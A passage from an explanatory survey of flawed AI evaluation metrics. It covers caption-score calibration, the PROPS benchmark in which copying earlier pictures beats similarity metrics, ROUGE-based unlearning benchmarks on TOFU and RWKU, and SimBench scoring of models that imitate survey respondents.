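Averaging matters more, because a leaderboard compares averages over many pictures, and random differences between shifts largely cancel out in an average. If the shifts are independent, as the appendix assumes, and again normally distributed, a 37% risk for single pairs falls to about 5% for averages over 25 pictures and less than 0.1% for averages over 100. Averaging would not help if an edit consistently favoured one system's captions, for instance because of their length or vocabulary. To check for this, researchers would need to score real systems' captions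 before and after the edits.

The appendix also reports that at a smaller gap of 0.3%, the risk from spatial edits often exceeds 70% for the metrics based on embeddings. But the appendix's formula can't give a risk above 50%, because both shifts come from the same distribution, so B is as likely to gain less than A as to gain more.

### Subtracting the sensitivity

As a remedy, Agarwal and colleagues propose invariance-calibrated scoring, which lowers a caption's score according to how much that score moves under harmless edits. For a picture x and caption c, let Δₜ(x, c) be the median absolute change in the score S across a family t of edits, such as the spatial ones. The calibrated score is

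Ŝ(x, c) = S(x, c) − λ Σ wₜ Δₜ(x, c),

where wₜ is the weight of each family and λ sets the strength of the correction. The researchers chose λ so that the metric's rank correlation with UMIC and FLEUR fell by no more than 0.01. For CLIPScore this gave a λ of about 0.45.

They report that calibration halved CLIPScore's median sensitivity to spatial edits, from 5.4 to 2.7, and nearly halved that of PAC-S. For UMIC and FLEUR, sensitivity fell by less than a third. The estimated risk that moved objects would flip a CLIPScore ranking fell from 36% to 15%.

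The formula doesn't explain this improvement. Suppose a picture scores 0.70 upright and 0.75 upside down, and vertical flips are the only edit. Flipping the second picture restores the first, so both have a sensitivity of 0.05. With λ at 0.45 and a weight of 1, each score drops by 0.0225, so the gap between them is still 0.05. If a family contains several edits, the two scores can drop by different amounts, but the formula doesn't ensure that the higher one drops more.

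Subtracting sensitivity could also favour vague captions. If a precise caption scores 0.72 with a sensitivity of 0.08, and a vaguer one scores 0.70 with a sensitivity of 0.02, their calibrated scores are 0.684 and 0.691, so the vaguer caption ranks higher. Wang and colleagues found a related trade-off when they retrained CLIP to give a panoramic picture the same score however far they rotated the view. The scores became more stable, but the model became slightly worse at its original task of judging how well pictures and text match.

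Agreement with UMIC and FLEUR does little to rule out such drawbacks, because both metrics shift under the same edits. Agarwal and colleagues also compared the calibrated scores with human preferences between pairs of captions, which is a better test. CLIPScore's accuracy changed by −0.8, −0.1 and +0.9 percentage points on three datasets, all within the measurement uncertainty.

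## Image generators and scores that reward copying earlier pictures

Many image generators draw pictures in sequence, for storyboards, illustrated stories or repeated edits of a photograph. Anything a new request doesn't change should look the same as before. A common measure of this is how close the new picture's embedding is to those of the earlier pictures. But a system can score well by returning a copy of an earlier picture. *PROPS* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that four widely used similarity metrics all give a copy of a story's opening picture a higher score than the correct next picture.

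### Keeping an object's current look

In the PROPS benchmark, a system receives the story so far as a series of pictures, with a short script for each new one, and then a script for the picture it must draw. The scripts mention only what changes. In one story, the last script says a man is now wearing headphones. The plaque behind him changed two shots earlier, and only one picture shows the new plaque. The system has to add the headphones and copy the new plaque from that picture. Of three generated pictures, one brought back the old plaque, one got the new plaque wrong, and one showed the new plaque correctly. Hao and colleagues call the loss of an object's current look "prop drift". The error can spread because each generated picture becomes part of the history for the next.

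Similarity seems a natural measure of success here, since most of a correct picture should match the earlier ones. *ViStoryBench* (Zhuang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a leaderboard for illustrated stories, uses it to score characters. Its program crops each character from a generated picture, embeds the crop, and averages the cosines between these embeddings and those of crops from reference pictures.

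But a similarity score also rises when a system fails to make the requested change, and it can miss small mistakes. *A Threshold-Free Visual-Semantic Matching Metric for Evaluating Consistency in Subject-Driven Image Generation* (2026) compared several metrics with a reference measure of inconsistency on 80 pairs of pictures. The correlation was 0.014 for CLIP similarity, 0.110 for DINOv2 (an image-embedding model trained without captions) and 0.634 for the paper's own metric.

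### Earlier tests in which a copy won

Souček, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *ShowHowTo*, trained a model to illustrate the steps of a task, such as a recipe, starting from a photo of the user's kitchen. To check that a generated picture stayed in the same kitchen, they used DINOv2 to find the most similar picture in the test set, then checked whether that picture came from the same video as the input photo. They left the input photo out of the search so that a model could not score well by copying it. Even so, a copy of the input scored 0.62 and their model 0.34, probably because other frames of the video show the same room. On a second dataset, the copy scored 0.26 and the model 0.12. The copy matched the steps no better than random pictures did.

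The same metric also gave similar scores to two real systems that people judged differently. AURORA, an image editor that tends to make small local changes, scored 0.33, almost level with the new model. But when nine people judged which sequence was more likely to come from a single video, they chose the new model's over AURORA's 68% of the time.

Okamoto, Iizuka and Fukui (2026), in *InstructionCrafter*, point out that repeating one picture at every step gives the highest possible value of their consistency score, C. They therefore combine it with a step score, S, which is the share of pictures that match their own step's description better than any other step's:

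combined score = 5SC / (4S + C).

This doesn't remove the incentive to copy. A repeated picture has C = 1 but can be the best match for only one step, so on a six-step task S is 1/6 and the combined score is 0.50. Their own system did best in their comparison, averaging 0.460 on tasks of two to eight steps, while the real video frames averaged 0.441. The repeated picture would fall below 0.460 only on tasks of seven or eight steps.

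Zhuang and colleagues tested a baseline that pastes in the character's reference picture. It scored 0.929 for character similarity, compared with about 0.43 for StoryGen, a real system, but only 1.21 out of 4 for following the script. They left the baseline out of the ranking and added a separate measure of copying. For generators that make new pictures of a particular subject, *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) advises against using identity scores alone, because near-copies can score almost perfectly. For photos of people, *AnyPhoto* (2026) uses similarity to the true target picture, rather than to the input photo, as its main identity score.

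Measures like these can expose a plain copy, but they are less useful when a system draws a new picture and gets an object's appearance wrong, especially if the object is small.

### Two histories for one request

PROPS addresses this with pairs of "twin" histories that end in the same request but leave one object with different looks. In one pair, history A opens with a picture of a painting in look B. A later script says the painting has been replaced, and that script's picture shows look A. History B has the same scripts but swaps the looks, so the painting ends in look B. The final script describes an action and doesn't mention the painting's appearance.

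The correct answer is therefore look A after history A and look B after history B. A generator that always draws look A can be right on only one side, and so can one that uses only the scripts, because the scripts don't distinguish the two histories. SenseNova-U1.5, an open model that reads and draws pictures, failed on both sides, keeping the old painting after history A and drawing no painting after history B.

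Each side of a pair has to pass two checks:

- **Follow** tests the look. An AI judge, Gemma-4, sees close-ups of both looks along with the generated picture, and says which look appears in it, if either. It answers twice, with the close-ups in swapped order, and must name the correct look both times.
- **Exec** tests the action. The judge answers yes-or-no questions about the change in the script, such as whether a fridge door is open. There are 2.2 questions per request on average, and the picture must pass all of them.

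The opening picture shows the object's current look in 1,236 of the 2,257 pairs, so a copy of it passes Follow on 54.9% of sides. The copy almost never shows the new action, so it passes Exec on only 0.7% of sides. A pair counts only if both sides pass both checks, and the copy's overall score is 0.1%.

Copying the latest picture scores 0.0%, because the current look always appears at least two shots back. *Non-Markov Multi-Round Conversational Image Generation with History-Conditioned MLLMs* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing tests of repeated editing, by contrast, let models do well while largely ignoring everything before the latest picture.

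The painting pair belongs to the Resist group, in which the history also contains a competing look. In the Recall group, the system must recover a look from several shots earlier. In the Reuse group, it must keep a look that it drew itself from a single mention in a script. The overall score is the average of the three group scores.

A system can pass Reuse pairs without using the pictures, by carrying the description forward as text. In a 600-pair sample, a pipeline that was given only the scripts passed 42.6% of Reuse pairs but almost no Recall or Resist pairs. Its overall score of 14.3% was higher than those of 20 of the 25 open systems, so a low but non-zero overall score is weak evidence that a system uses the pictures.

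### How the similarity metrics rank a copy

Hao and colleagues then compared PROPS with existing metrics on 152 pairs and seven sets of outputs. The seven sets were the true next pictures, copies of the opening picture, copies of the previous picture, and the outputs of four generators. Besides CLIP and DINOv2, the metrics included SigLIP, which, like CLIP, embeds both pictures and text, and DreamSim, which is designed to match human judgements of visual similarity. Three AI judges also rated each output from 0 to 10 for consistency with its history.

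The table gives the rank of the opening-picture copy and of the true picture among the seven. The last column shows how well each metric detects the correct look on 240 outputs that a person had labelled. For each output, the researchers subtracted its score against the twin history from its score against its own history. The AUC is the probability that this difference is larger for an output with the correct look than for one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

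| Metric | Rank of the copy | Rank of the true picture | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1 | 3 | 0.59 |
| SigLIP | 1 | 3 | 0.62 |
| DINOv2 | 1 | 3 | 0.72 |
| DreamSim | 1 | 3 | 0.74 |
| Rating by Gemma-4 | 6 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Rating by GPT-5.5 | 6 | 3 | 0.64 |
| Rating by Qwen3.8 | 7 | 4 | 0.55 |
| PROPS | 6 | 1 | 0.85 |

The similarity scores in the table compare each output with the one earlier picture that shows the object's current look. Although choosing the relevant picture should help the metrics, in half of the 152 pairs it is the opening picture, so a copy of the opening picture gets the maximum score. The true picture shows a new action, so it cannot match the opening picture exactly. When outputs were compared with the whole history instead, the copy still came first under all four metrics, and the true picture came third or fourth.

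The AI judges put the copy near the bottom, but they hardly noticed which look an object had. Each judge rated the same output with its own history and with the twin history. The judges gave the correct history the higher rating on only 52 to 61% of sides, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3.8 and GPT-5.5 also gave the same rating twice in at most two thirds of cases. Asking judges to rate the whole sequence of pictures gave similar results, including the lowest AUC of all, 0.53 for Qwen3.8. Gemma-4 did much better as the PROPS judge, where it only had to choose between two close-ups.

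Hao and colleagues compared their own test with its rivals, and parts of the result follow from how they built the test. They discarded the 5.2% of candidate pairs in which the true pictures failed the checks, so the true pictures were bound to score 100%. They also discarded any action question that an earlier picture of the same place could answer, so copies were bound to fail Exec. The AUC comparison favours PROPS too, because the person who labelled the outputs saw the same close-ups as the PROPS judge. The close-ups don't explain the whole lead, though, because DreamSim still had an AUC of only 0.74 when the researchers applied it to a crop of the object.

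None of these choices explains why the similarity metrics rank a copy above the true picture. The comparison gives no ranks for the four generators, so it doesn't show how much the metrics would misorder real systems. A leaderboard that combined similarity with a separate score for the action would also rank a pure copier lower.

### Systems that do the action and lose the object

Hao and colleagues tested 34 systems, 25 open and nine closed. The best open system, FLUX.3-klein, scored 30.4% on the full benchmark, and 20 of the open systems scored below 10%. The closed systems ran only on the 600-pair sample, where the highest score was 71.0%. The table compares some of the systems on that sample, with a copy of the opening picture for reference. Follow and Exec are percentages of sides.

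| System | Exec | Follow | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with GPT Image 2.5 | 92.3 | 86.7 | 71.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 88.5 | 75.4 | 50.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 89.4 | 65.8 | 39.3 |
| SenseNova-U1.5 | 88.5 | 47.6 | 29.8 |
| FLUX.3-klein | 84.5 | 54.1 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3.8 with Qwen-Image-Edit | 83.3 | 36.7 | 19.1 |
| Copy of the opening picture | 1.2 | 50.3 | 0.1 |

All nine closed systems carried out the action on 83 to 92% of sides, yet their overall scores ranged from 39.3 to 71.0%. A leaderboard that checked only the action would rank SenseNova-U1.5 level with Nano Banana 2, which passes far more pairs. SenseNova-U1.5 kept the correct look less often than the copy did. When SenseNova-U1.5 failed, it usually drew the action but gave the object neither of the two looks.

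Two of the systems in the table are agents. In each, a language model chooses up to three earlier pictures and writes an instruction, and an image editor draws the new picture. Replacing Qwen3.8 with GPT-5.6 as the planner, with the same editor, raised the score from 19.1% to 55.7%. Much of the difference came from choosing the right picture. GPT-5.6 passed the picture with the current look to the editor on 98% of sides, compared with 60% for Qwen3.8.

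Scoring in pairs also removes some lucky successes. In the three highest-scoring runs on the full benchmark, exactly one side passed in 24 to 28% of pairs, and a test with a single history per request could count that side as a success. *State World Models* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design for video. Its paired clips start from the same picture and action but differ in a hidden fact, such as whether a player holds the key to a locked chest. Given only the rules and the hidden fact, the best of 11 video models produced the correct ending for both clips in 32% of pairs.

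### Removing and shuffling the history

Hao and colleagues tested which pictures SenseNova-U1.5 relied on by changing the history it was given, without changing the model. Its overall score fell from 29.8% to 0.1% when it had only the scripts, and to 0.4% when it also had the previous picture. The model still carried out the action on 86 to 89% of sides, so the missing history would barely have affected the results of a test of the action.

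Replacing just the opening picture with a grey one lowered the overall score to 13.7%. But on pairs like the painting, where the opening picture shows how the object used to look, the same change raised the score from 4.0% to 25.3%. The model had been relying on the opening picture even after the object was replaced in the script.

Shuffling the pictures lowered the overall score to 17.2%. A model that uses the history should score lower after shuffling, because the order determines which look is current. An average similarity to all the earlier pictures would be the same in any order, so it cannot distinguish a current look from an outdated one.

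The researchers also reworded the opening phrase of every script, for example from "Back at" to "The action moves to", and SenseNova-U1.5 dropped from 29.8 to 23.9%. Its standard deviation over three random seeds was only 1.3 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the edit may not fully preserve the meaning, because "Back at" indicates that the story is returning to an earlier place and the neutral wording doesn't.

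### How reliable the PROPS ranking is

The PROPS judge agreed with a human annotator on whether a side passed in 86.2% of 240 cases. Two annotators who labelled 77 of the same cases agreed with each other on 87.0%, so there was little room for the judge to do better. The judge matched the first annotator only 66.7% of the time on the harder choice between look A, look B and neither.

The AI judge's mistakes also made the systems look more alike. On the labelled sides, human pass rates ranged from 11.1% for BAGEL, a weaker open model, to 42.0% for Nano Banana 2. The judge gave them 20.0% and 34.0%. The human and AI rankings of the five systems in this sample had a Spearman correlation of 0.80, with two pairs of neighbouring systems swapped.

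Large gaps between systems remain when the judge changes. When Qwen3.8 replaced Gemma-4 as judge, the two rankings of 16 systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.97, which corresponds to two reversed pairs out of 120. Small gaps are less reliable. SenseNova-U1.5 leads FLUX.3-klein by 0.8 points in the table, but FLUX.3-klein leads by 1.1 points when the scores are averaged over three seeds and by 3.6 on the full benchmark.

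## Unlearning benchmarks scored by word overlap

Machine unlearning is further training that makes a language model forget specified knowledge while keeping the rest. On most leaderboards a system scores higher when its output is closer to the reference, but on an unlearning benchmark it scores higher when its answers about the facts it should forget are further from the reference. Many of these benchmarks measure closeness with ROUGE-L, so a model can score well while still stating a fact in different words. Researchers who reworded the questions and judged the meaning of the answers found much more remaining knowledge. This changed the ranking of methods considerably in some cases and hardly at all in others.

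### Forget sets, retain sets and TOFU

Language models memorize personal information and copyrighted text from their training data, and some acquire knowledge that could help people cause harm. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased. Retraining the model without the data would be the surest remedy, but that costs too much for a large model, so unlearning methods adjust the existing one. Testers then ask it questions about information it should have lost (the forget set) and information it should have kept (the retain set). *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 82% used this design.

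One of the most popular benchmarks is *TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built from 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model's earlier training data can't have included them. Researchers can also train a second model on only the remaining authors, to see how a model behaves if it never learned the others. None of the methods tested in the original paper unlearned effectively.

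*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) describes TOFU's two aggregate scores. Model Utility is a harmonic mean of several measures, including ROUGE, of what the model still knows. Forget Quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. The test uses the Truth Ratio, which compares the probability a model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to the right one.

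ROUGE-L on the forget set usually appears next to these scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still reports it that way. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses other data and takes the average ROUGE-L score as the "forget rate".

### Two replies scored by hand

*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the version common on TOFU:

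ROUGE-L = LCS(reference, reply) / (number of words in the reference),

where LCS is the length of the longest shared word sequence.

Suppose two models are asked who was the first person executed in the Salem witch trials, and the stored answer is the twelve-word sentence "The first person executed in the Salem witch trials was Bridget Bishop." One model replies, "Bridget Bishop was hanged before anyone else." The longest sequence it shares with the stored answer is "Bridget Bishop", so it scores 2/12, or 0.17. The other replies, "The first person executed in the Salem witch trials was Sarah Good." Ten words match in order, so it scores 10/12, or 0.83. If the models are supposed to forget Bishop, the first reply looks like a success and the second like a failure, even though only the first reply names her.

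Software can exaggerate the problem by treating words as different when only their capitalisation or punctuation differs. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the reply "Of France, Paris is the capital" a score of 0.17 against "The capital of France is Paris". The score is 0.5 if "Of" is matched with "of" and "France," with "France".

Zero is not the ideal score either, because a model that has learned how the answers are phrased but never seen the fact may well write the right sentence with the wrong name, as in the Sarah Good reply, and so score above zero. A model that outputs gibberish scores close to zero. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore used the retrained model's ROUGE score as the target.

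A system can even pass TOFU without unlearning anything. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches each question and answer for the full names of the forgotten authors and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with an apology. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions and handled all the retain questions correctly. It works because nearly every TOFU pair contains an author's full name, but real requests often would not.

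### A judge and fifteen wordings

Singh and colleagues replaced ROUGE with an AI judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is given the question, the stored answer and the model's reply, and classifies the reply as correct or incorrect. They also created a dataset, Less Prominent Facts (LPF), with 100 forget questions and 500 retain questions about five historical events and related topics. The answers are names, dates and places that a model is unlikely to guess. Many TOFU questions, by contrast, need only a yes or no, so a model that guesses would almost certainly answer at least one of many rewordings correctly.

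Three small language models each wrote five paraphrases of every forget question. The unlearned model answers all fifteen, then answers them again with a few unrelated questions and answers placed in front. A fact counts as forgotten only if every reply is wrong. With c = 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, N facts and m versions of each question, the two ways of scoring are

average = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

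worst case = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cᵢⱼ.

If a model reveals 30 of 100 facts, each in response to just one of 30 prompt versions, its average leak rate is 1% and its worst-case leak rate is 30%.

In a test of models that had been through unlearning without paraphrases, the worst case was up to 43 points higher than the score on the original questions alone. The largest gap was for RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal representation of the forgotten material. But the score of the original model, which had unlearned nothing, also rose by 31 points, so some of the increase comes from asking so many times. A model with an independent 2% chance of answering correctly on each try would get 45% of facts right at least once in thirty tries. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) adopts the protocol but reports how far each method lowers the worst case relative to the original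 model. Repeated asking raises both scores, so comparing them reduces this problem.

The judge seems dependable on short factual answers. Six people checked 360 of its verdicts and agreed unanimously with one another on 96.7% of them. However, they saw each verdict before giving their own opinion, which may have biased them towards it. Replacing the judge with a newer Gemini model changed the worst-case scores by at most one point. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared a different judge with human labels on 192 TOFU facts. The two agreed closely on whether a reply fully disclosed a fact (a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although the judge's rate of full disclosure was 4.1 points lower. In *GRACE* (2026), three judge models agreed strongly on five of six aspects of answer quality.

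### How far the order of methods changes

Singh and colleagues compared the old and new scores on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, using nine paraphrases of each question. The table shows the results on the question-answering part of RWKU, where lower is better in both columns.

| Method | ROUGE-L | Worst-case accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1.6 | 22.1 |
| JensUn | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 19.6 | 42.0 |
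| NPO | 22.3 | 50.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 34.6 | 68.7 |
| Rejection tuning | 46.3 | 74.8 |

Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the forget set, and GradDiff does the same but also trains on the retain set. DPO and NPO train the model away from its original answers. Rejection tuning trains it to say that it doesn't know, and JensUn, which Singh and colleagues developed, trains it to reply "No idea".

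According to the paper, the new metric changes the ranking, but it reverses only one pair out of fifteen (Kendall's tau of 0.87). On fill-in-the-blank questions, it reverses no pairs and breaks a tie between DPO and NPO. The gaps between methods changed much more. GradDiff and JensUn scored almost the same on ROUGE-L, but under the new metric GradDiff left more than three times as many facts recoverable as JensUn. The comparison changes both the judge and the number of wordings, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

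*SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) tests rewording more cleanly, because it uses a GPT judge to score answers to both the original TOFU questions and paraphrases of them. The forget set had 40 questions about two authors. Paraphrasing raised the share of facts revealed from 8.3% to 36.7% for PDU, which limits how much retained knowledge a model may lose, and from 36% to 49% for BLUR, which prioritises forgetting over retention.

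The original model's score fell from 82.5% to 50% on the paraphrases, probably because it had learned the answers with the original wording. This drop makes PDU's result more serious, because the PDU model revealed about a tenth as many facts as the original model on the original questions but almost three quarters as many on the paraphrases. BLUR's score was practically the same as the original model's.

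The ROUGE-L scores did partly predict this, however. Choi and colleagues tuned the methods to reach a ROUGE-L of 0.03 or less on the forget set, but PDU and BLUR scored 0.17 and 0.28. Six methods that met the target also have results on the paraphrases, and none revealed more than 2.5% of the facts on average. In this test, only a very low ROUGE-L on the original wording was a good sign that forgetting would survive a paraphrase.

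### Testing the metrics themselves

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested which metrics can be trusted, using models whose knowledge they controlled. They trained 30 models on the TOFU facts to be forgotten, presented in various formats, and 30 on similar material without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it scores a model with the knowledge higher than one without it, so scoring at random gives 0.5.

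They tested robustness on about 400 unlearned models. A metric's robustness score drops if a model that seemed to have lost the facts appears to have them again after compression, or regains them in later training faster than a model that never had them. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, which is low if either one is low. The table shows five of the twelve metrics.

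| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE with paraphrases | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Extraction Strength is the length of the longest ending of the stored answer that a model can complete exactly, as a share of the whole answer. Exact Memorization is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly. Paraphrasing made ROUGE much more faithful but slightly less robust, so its overall score hardly changed.

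All of these results come from one small model on TOFU, and the twelve metrics did not include an AI judge. Yüce and colleagues later provided part of the missing comparison. They point out that Extraction Strength requires an exact match, so a model that reproduces all of an answer except its last word scores zero. They also scored eight methods in two ways. One score was Extraction Strength on the retain set minus Extraction Strength on the forget set. The other, measured with an AI judge and paraphrases, was the reduction in forget-set knowledge minus the loss of retained knowledge.

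The two rankings have a Kendall's tau of only 0.43, with eight of 28 pairs reversed. ATWU, the researchers' own method, came first on both. FUNDIAL, which targets the nouns in an answer, fell from second to seventh, which accounts for five of the reversals. It had almost tied with ATWU on Extraction Strength (0.712 against 0.717), but its judged score was less than half of ATWU's (35.4 against 78.1). The other three reversals are among methods that were nearly level on Extraction Strength, and each method had only one final run, so those reversals could be due to chance.

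Even with trusted metrics, the ranking depends on how a leaderboard combines them. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods by the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and general usefulness. GradDiff had by far the highest forgetting score, 0.97, but came last. The retrained model, which never saw the facts, scored only 0.31 for forgetting, and the privacy score penalizes methods that behave too differently from that model. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, came first with a forgetting score of 0.32. The researchers warn that other ways of combining the scores give very different rankings.

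### Scoring the knowledge a model should keep

Worst-case scoring suits the forget set because a single correct reply is enough to expose a person's data. Singh and colleagues justify the rule by citing the legal right to erasure. On the retain set, the equivalent rule would count a fact as kept only if the model answered every wording of the question correctly. With fifteen wordings, a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each one correctly would pass on only about 21% of facts, even though a user asking once would get the right answer 90% of the time.

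Yüce and colleagues call worst-case scoring "overly pessimistic" for the retain set, because a paraphrase can lead a model to phrase a valid answer differently. Like Singh and colleagues, they use the average there instead. Singh and colleagues asked a JensUn-trained model 400 questions on related topics, each in ten wordings. The model refused 3.4% of the time on average, but the rate was 11.8% when a question counted as refused if any of its wordings drew a refusal.

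Strict scoring of the forget set can also favour methods that damage the model. In the TOFU tests by Yüce and colleagues, JensUn removed the most knowledge, cutting the worst-case score by 98%. But its general answers became so repetitive that they scored only 11 against the original model's, where 50 means equal quality. On LPF, JensUn scored 48 on the same scale (0.48 in the paper's units). A ranking by forgetting alone would put it first in both cases.

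Average scores on the retain set can hide a complete loss in one area. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the Challenger disaster, then asked it about other facts about the same space shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. The original model answered 44% of these shuttle questions correctly. With a narrow set of training questions, four of the six unlearning methods left the model unable to answer any of the shuttle questions. Three of those four still averaged 46 to 47% over the whole retain set, compared with 51% for the original model.

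Thaker and colleagues found a similar weakness with a simple consistency test. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, they replaced one wrong option with a term that appears often in the unlearned texts, leaving the correct answer unchanged. The original model's accuracy generally rose, but for a model unlearned with RMU, accuracy across all subjects fell by 28%.

Better training data reduces the damage. Peleg and colleagues also trained the model to keep answering questions about closely related facts and questions that share words or sentence patterns with the forget set. With this added data, their new method, JensUn++, cut worst-case knowledge of four topics from 95% to 3%, while accuracy on the most closely related facts fell from 44% to 38.7%.

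## Models that imitate people, judged by closeness to human answers

Benchmarks for simulated survey respondents reward a model for coming close to real people's answers, whereas unlearning benchmarks reward it for moving away from a stored answer. Surveys and experiments are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask language models to answer in people's place and need to know which models do this well. Consistency is harder to judge here than in earlier cases, because people also change their answers when a researcher repeats or reorders questions. A model that imitates people well should change its answers about as often as they do, and in the same direction.

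### How SimBench scores a simulated population

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as political opinions, personality, moral dilemmas and economic choices. The participants came from more than 130 countries. Each prompt describes a group of people, and the model must predict what share of the group chose each option.

The score uses the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It equals the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two to match. With P for people's answers, Q for the model's prediction and U for an even split across the options, the score is

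S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0.

Suppose 60% of people answer "agree", 30% "neutral" and 10% "disagree". An even split is 0.267 away from these answers. A model that predicts 50%, 30% and 20% is 0.10 away, so it scores 62.5. A model that predicts 90%, 5% and 5% is 0.30 away and scores −12.5. It correctly predicts the most popular answer but overestimates the share of people who agree so much that an even split is closer.

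When people split exactly evenly, TVD(P, U) is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average of TVD(P, U) over the dataset instead. If that average were 0.20, the 50/30/20 prediction would score 50.

### The SimBench ranking

Hu and colleagues tested 45 models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 40.80. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1, the best model with public weights, scored 34.52. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. All 45 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

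The score compares how far the model's predictions and an even split each are from people's answers. It doesn't measure the distance between the predictions and the even split, so it doesn't show that the best model's predictions are still closer to an even split than to people's answers, as Hu and colleagues write. For example, the 90/5/5 prediction scores below 0, yet it is much closer to people's answers (0.30) than to an even split (0.57).

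The ranking also depends on which questions a benchmark includes. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They sorted the questions by normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly people's answers are spread, from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, and on the most divisive questions tuning lowered the score. A benchmark with more divisive questions would therefore favour models without instruction tuning.

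Hu and colleagues also compared eight models' SimBench scores with their results on other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.939 with MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam; 0.71 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers; and 0.48 with a set of competition mathematics problems. They conclude that simulating people draws on broad, knowledge-intensive reasoning. Eight models are too few to establish firmly that these correlations differ. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from −0.34 to 0.89 for the mathematics problems.

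A high correlation with an exam could also mean that SimBench partly measures general knowledge, including knowledge of published survey results. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the datasets in training, though they argue that predicting a whole distribution makes memorised answers less useful.

### When the answer follows the letter "A"

Researchers compared models with survey populations before SimBench, and an early challenge to the practice concerned the order of the answer options. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They followed the standard method of the time, which treats the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters as its distribution of answers.

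All the models leaned towards whichever option was labelled "A". To cancel this out, the researchers repeated each question with its options in different orders and averaged the results. Models without instruction tuning, whatever their size, then gave almost evenly spread answers to every question, even one about whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to people, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

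An invented example shows how this affects a comparison with human groups. Suppose a model picks the first option 70% of the time, whatever the question. People in three towns answer a yes-or-no question, and the table gives the TVD between the model's answers and each town's. With two options, the TVD is the difference between the shares that answer yes.

| Town | People answering yes | Distance with "yes" first | Distance with "yes" second | Distance after averaging |
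|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 80% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Midtown | 55% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Southtown | 25% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The model has no information about any of the towns, yet it seems to represent Northtown when "yes" is listed first and Southtown when the options are reversed. Averaged over both orders, it answers yes half the time and comes closest to Midtown, but only because Midtown's residents are the most evenly divided.

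Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in three opinion surveys that earlier researchers had used. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) had reported that models without instruction tuning best matched people who were moderate, on lower incomes, or Protestant or Catholic, and poorly matched those over 65 or widowed. In the same survey, the well-matched groups had the most evenly spread answers within their categories, and the poorly matched groups had the least evenly spread.

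Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that averaging over option orders also changed the relative order of the real models and removed most of the differences between them. Those differences had come largely from how strongly each model reacted to letters and positions. In the invented example, a second model that picks the first option 55% of the time would match Midtown exactly when "yes" comes first, but after averaging it would be indistinguishable from the first model.

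These results come from an earlier generation of models and from a method that reads probabilities from answer letters. SimBench asks instruction-tuned models to state percentages in words, which Hu and colleagues found matches human answers better than letter probabilities do. Its formula also gives a score of 0 to a model that spreads its answers evenly across the options. But the score doesn't measure whether the stated percentages change when the options are reordered.

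### Belief questions are less stable than factual ones

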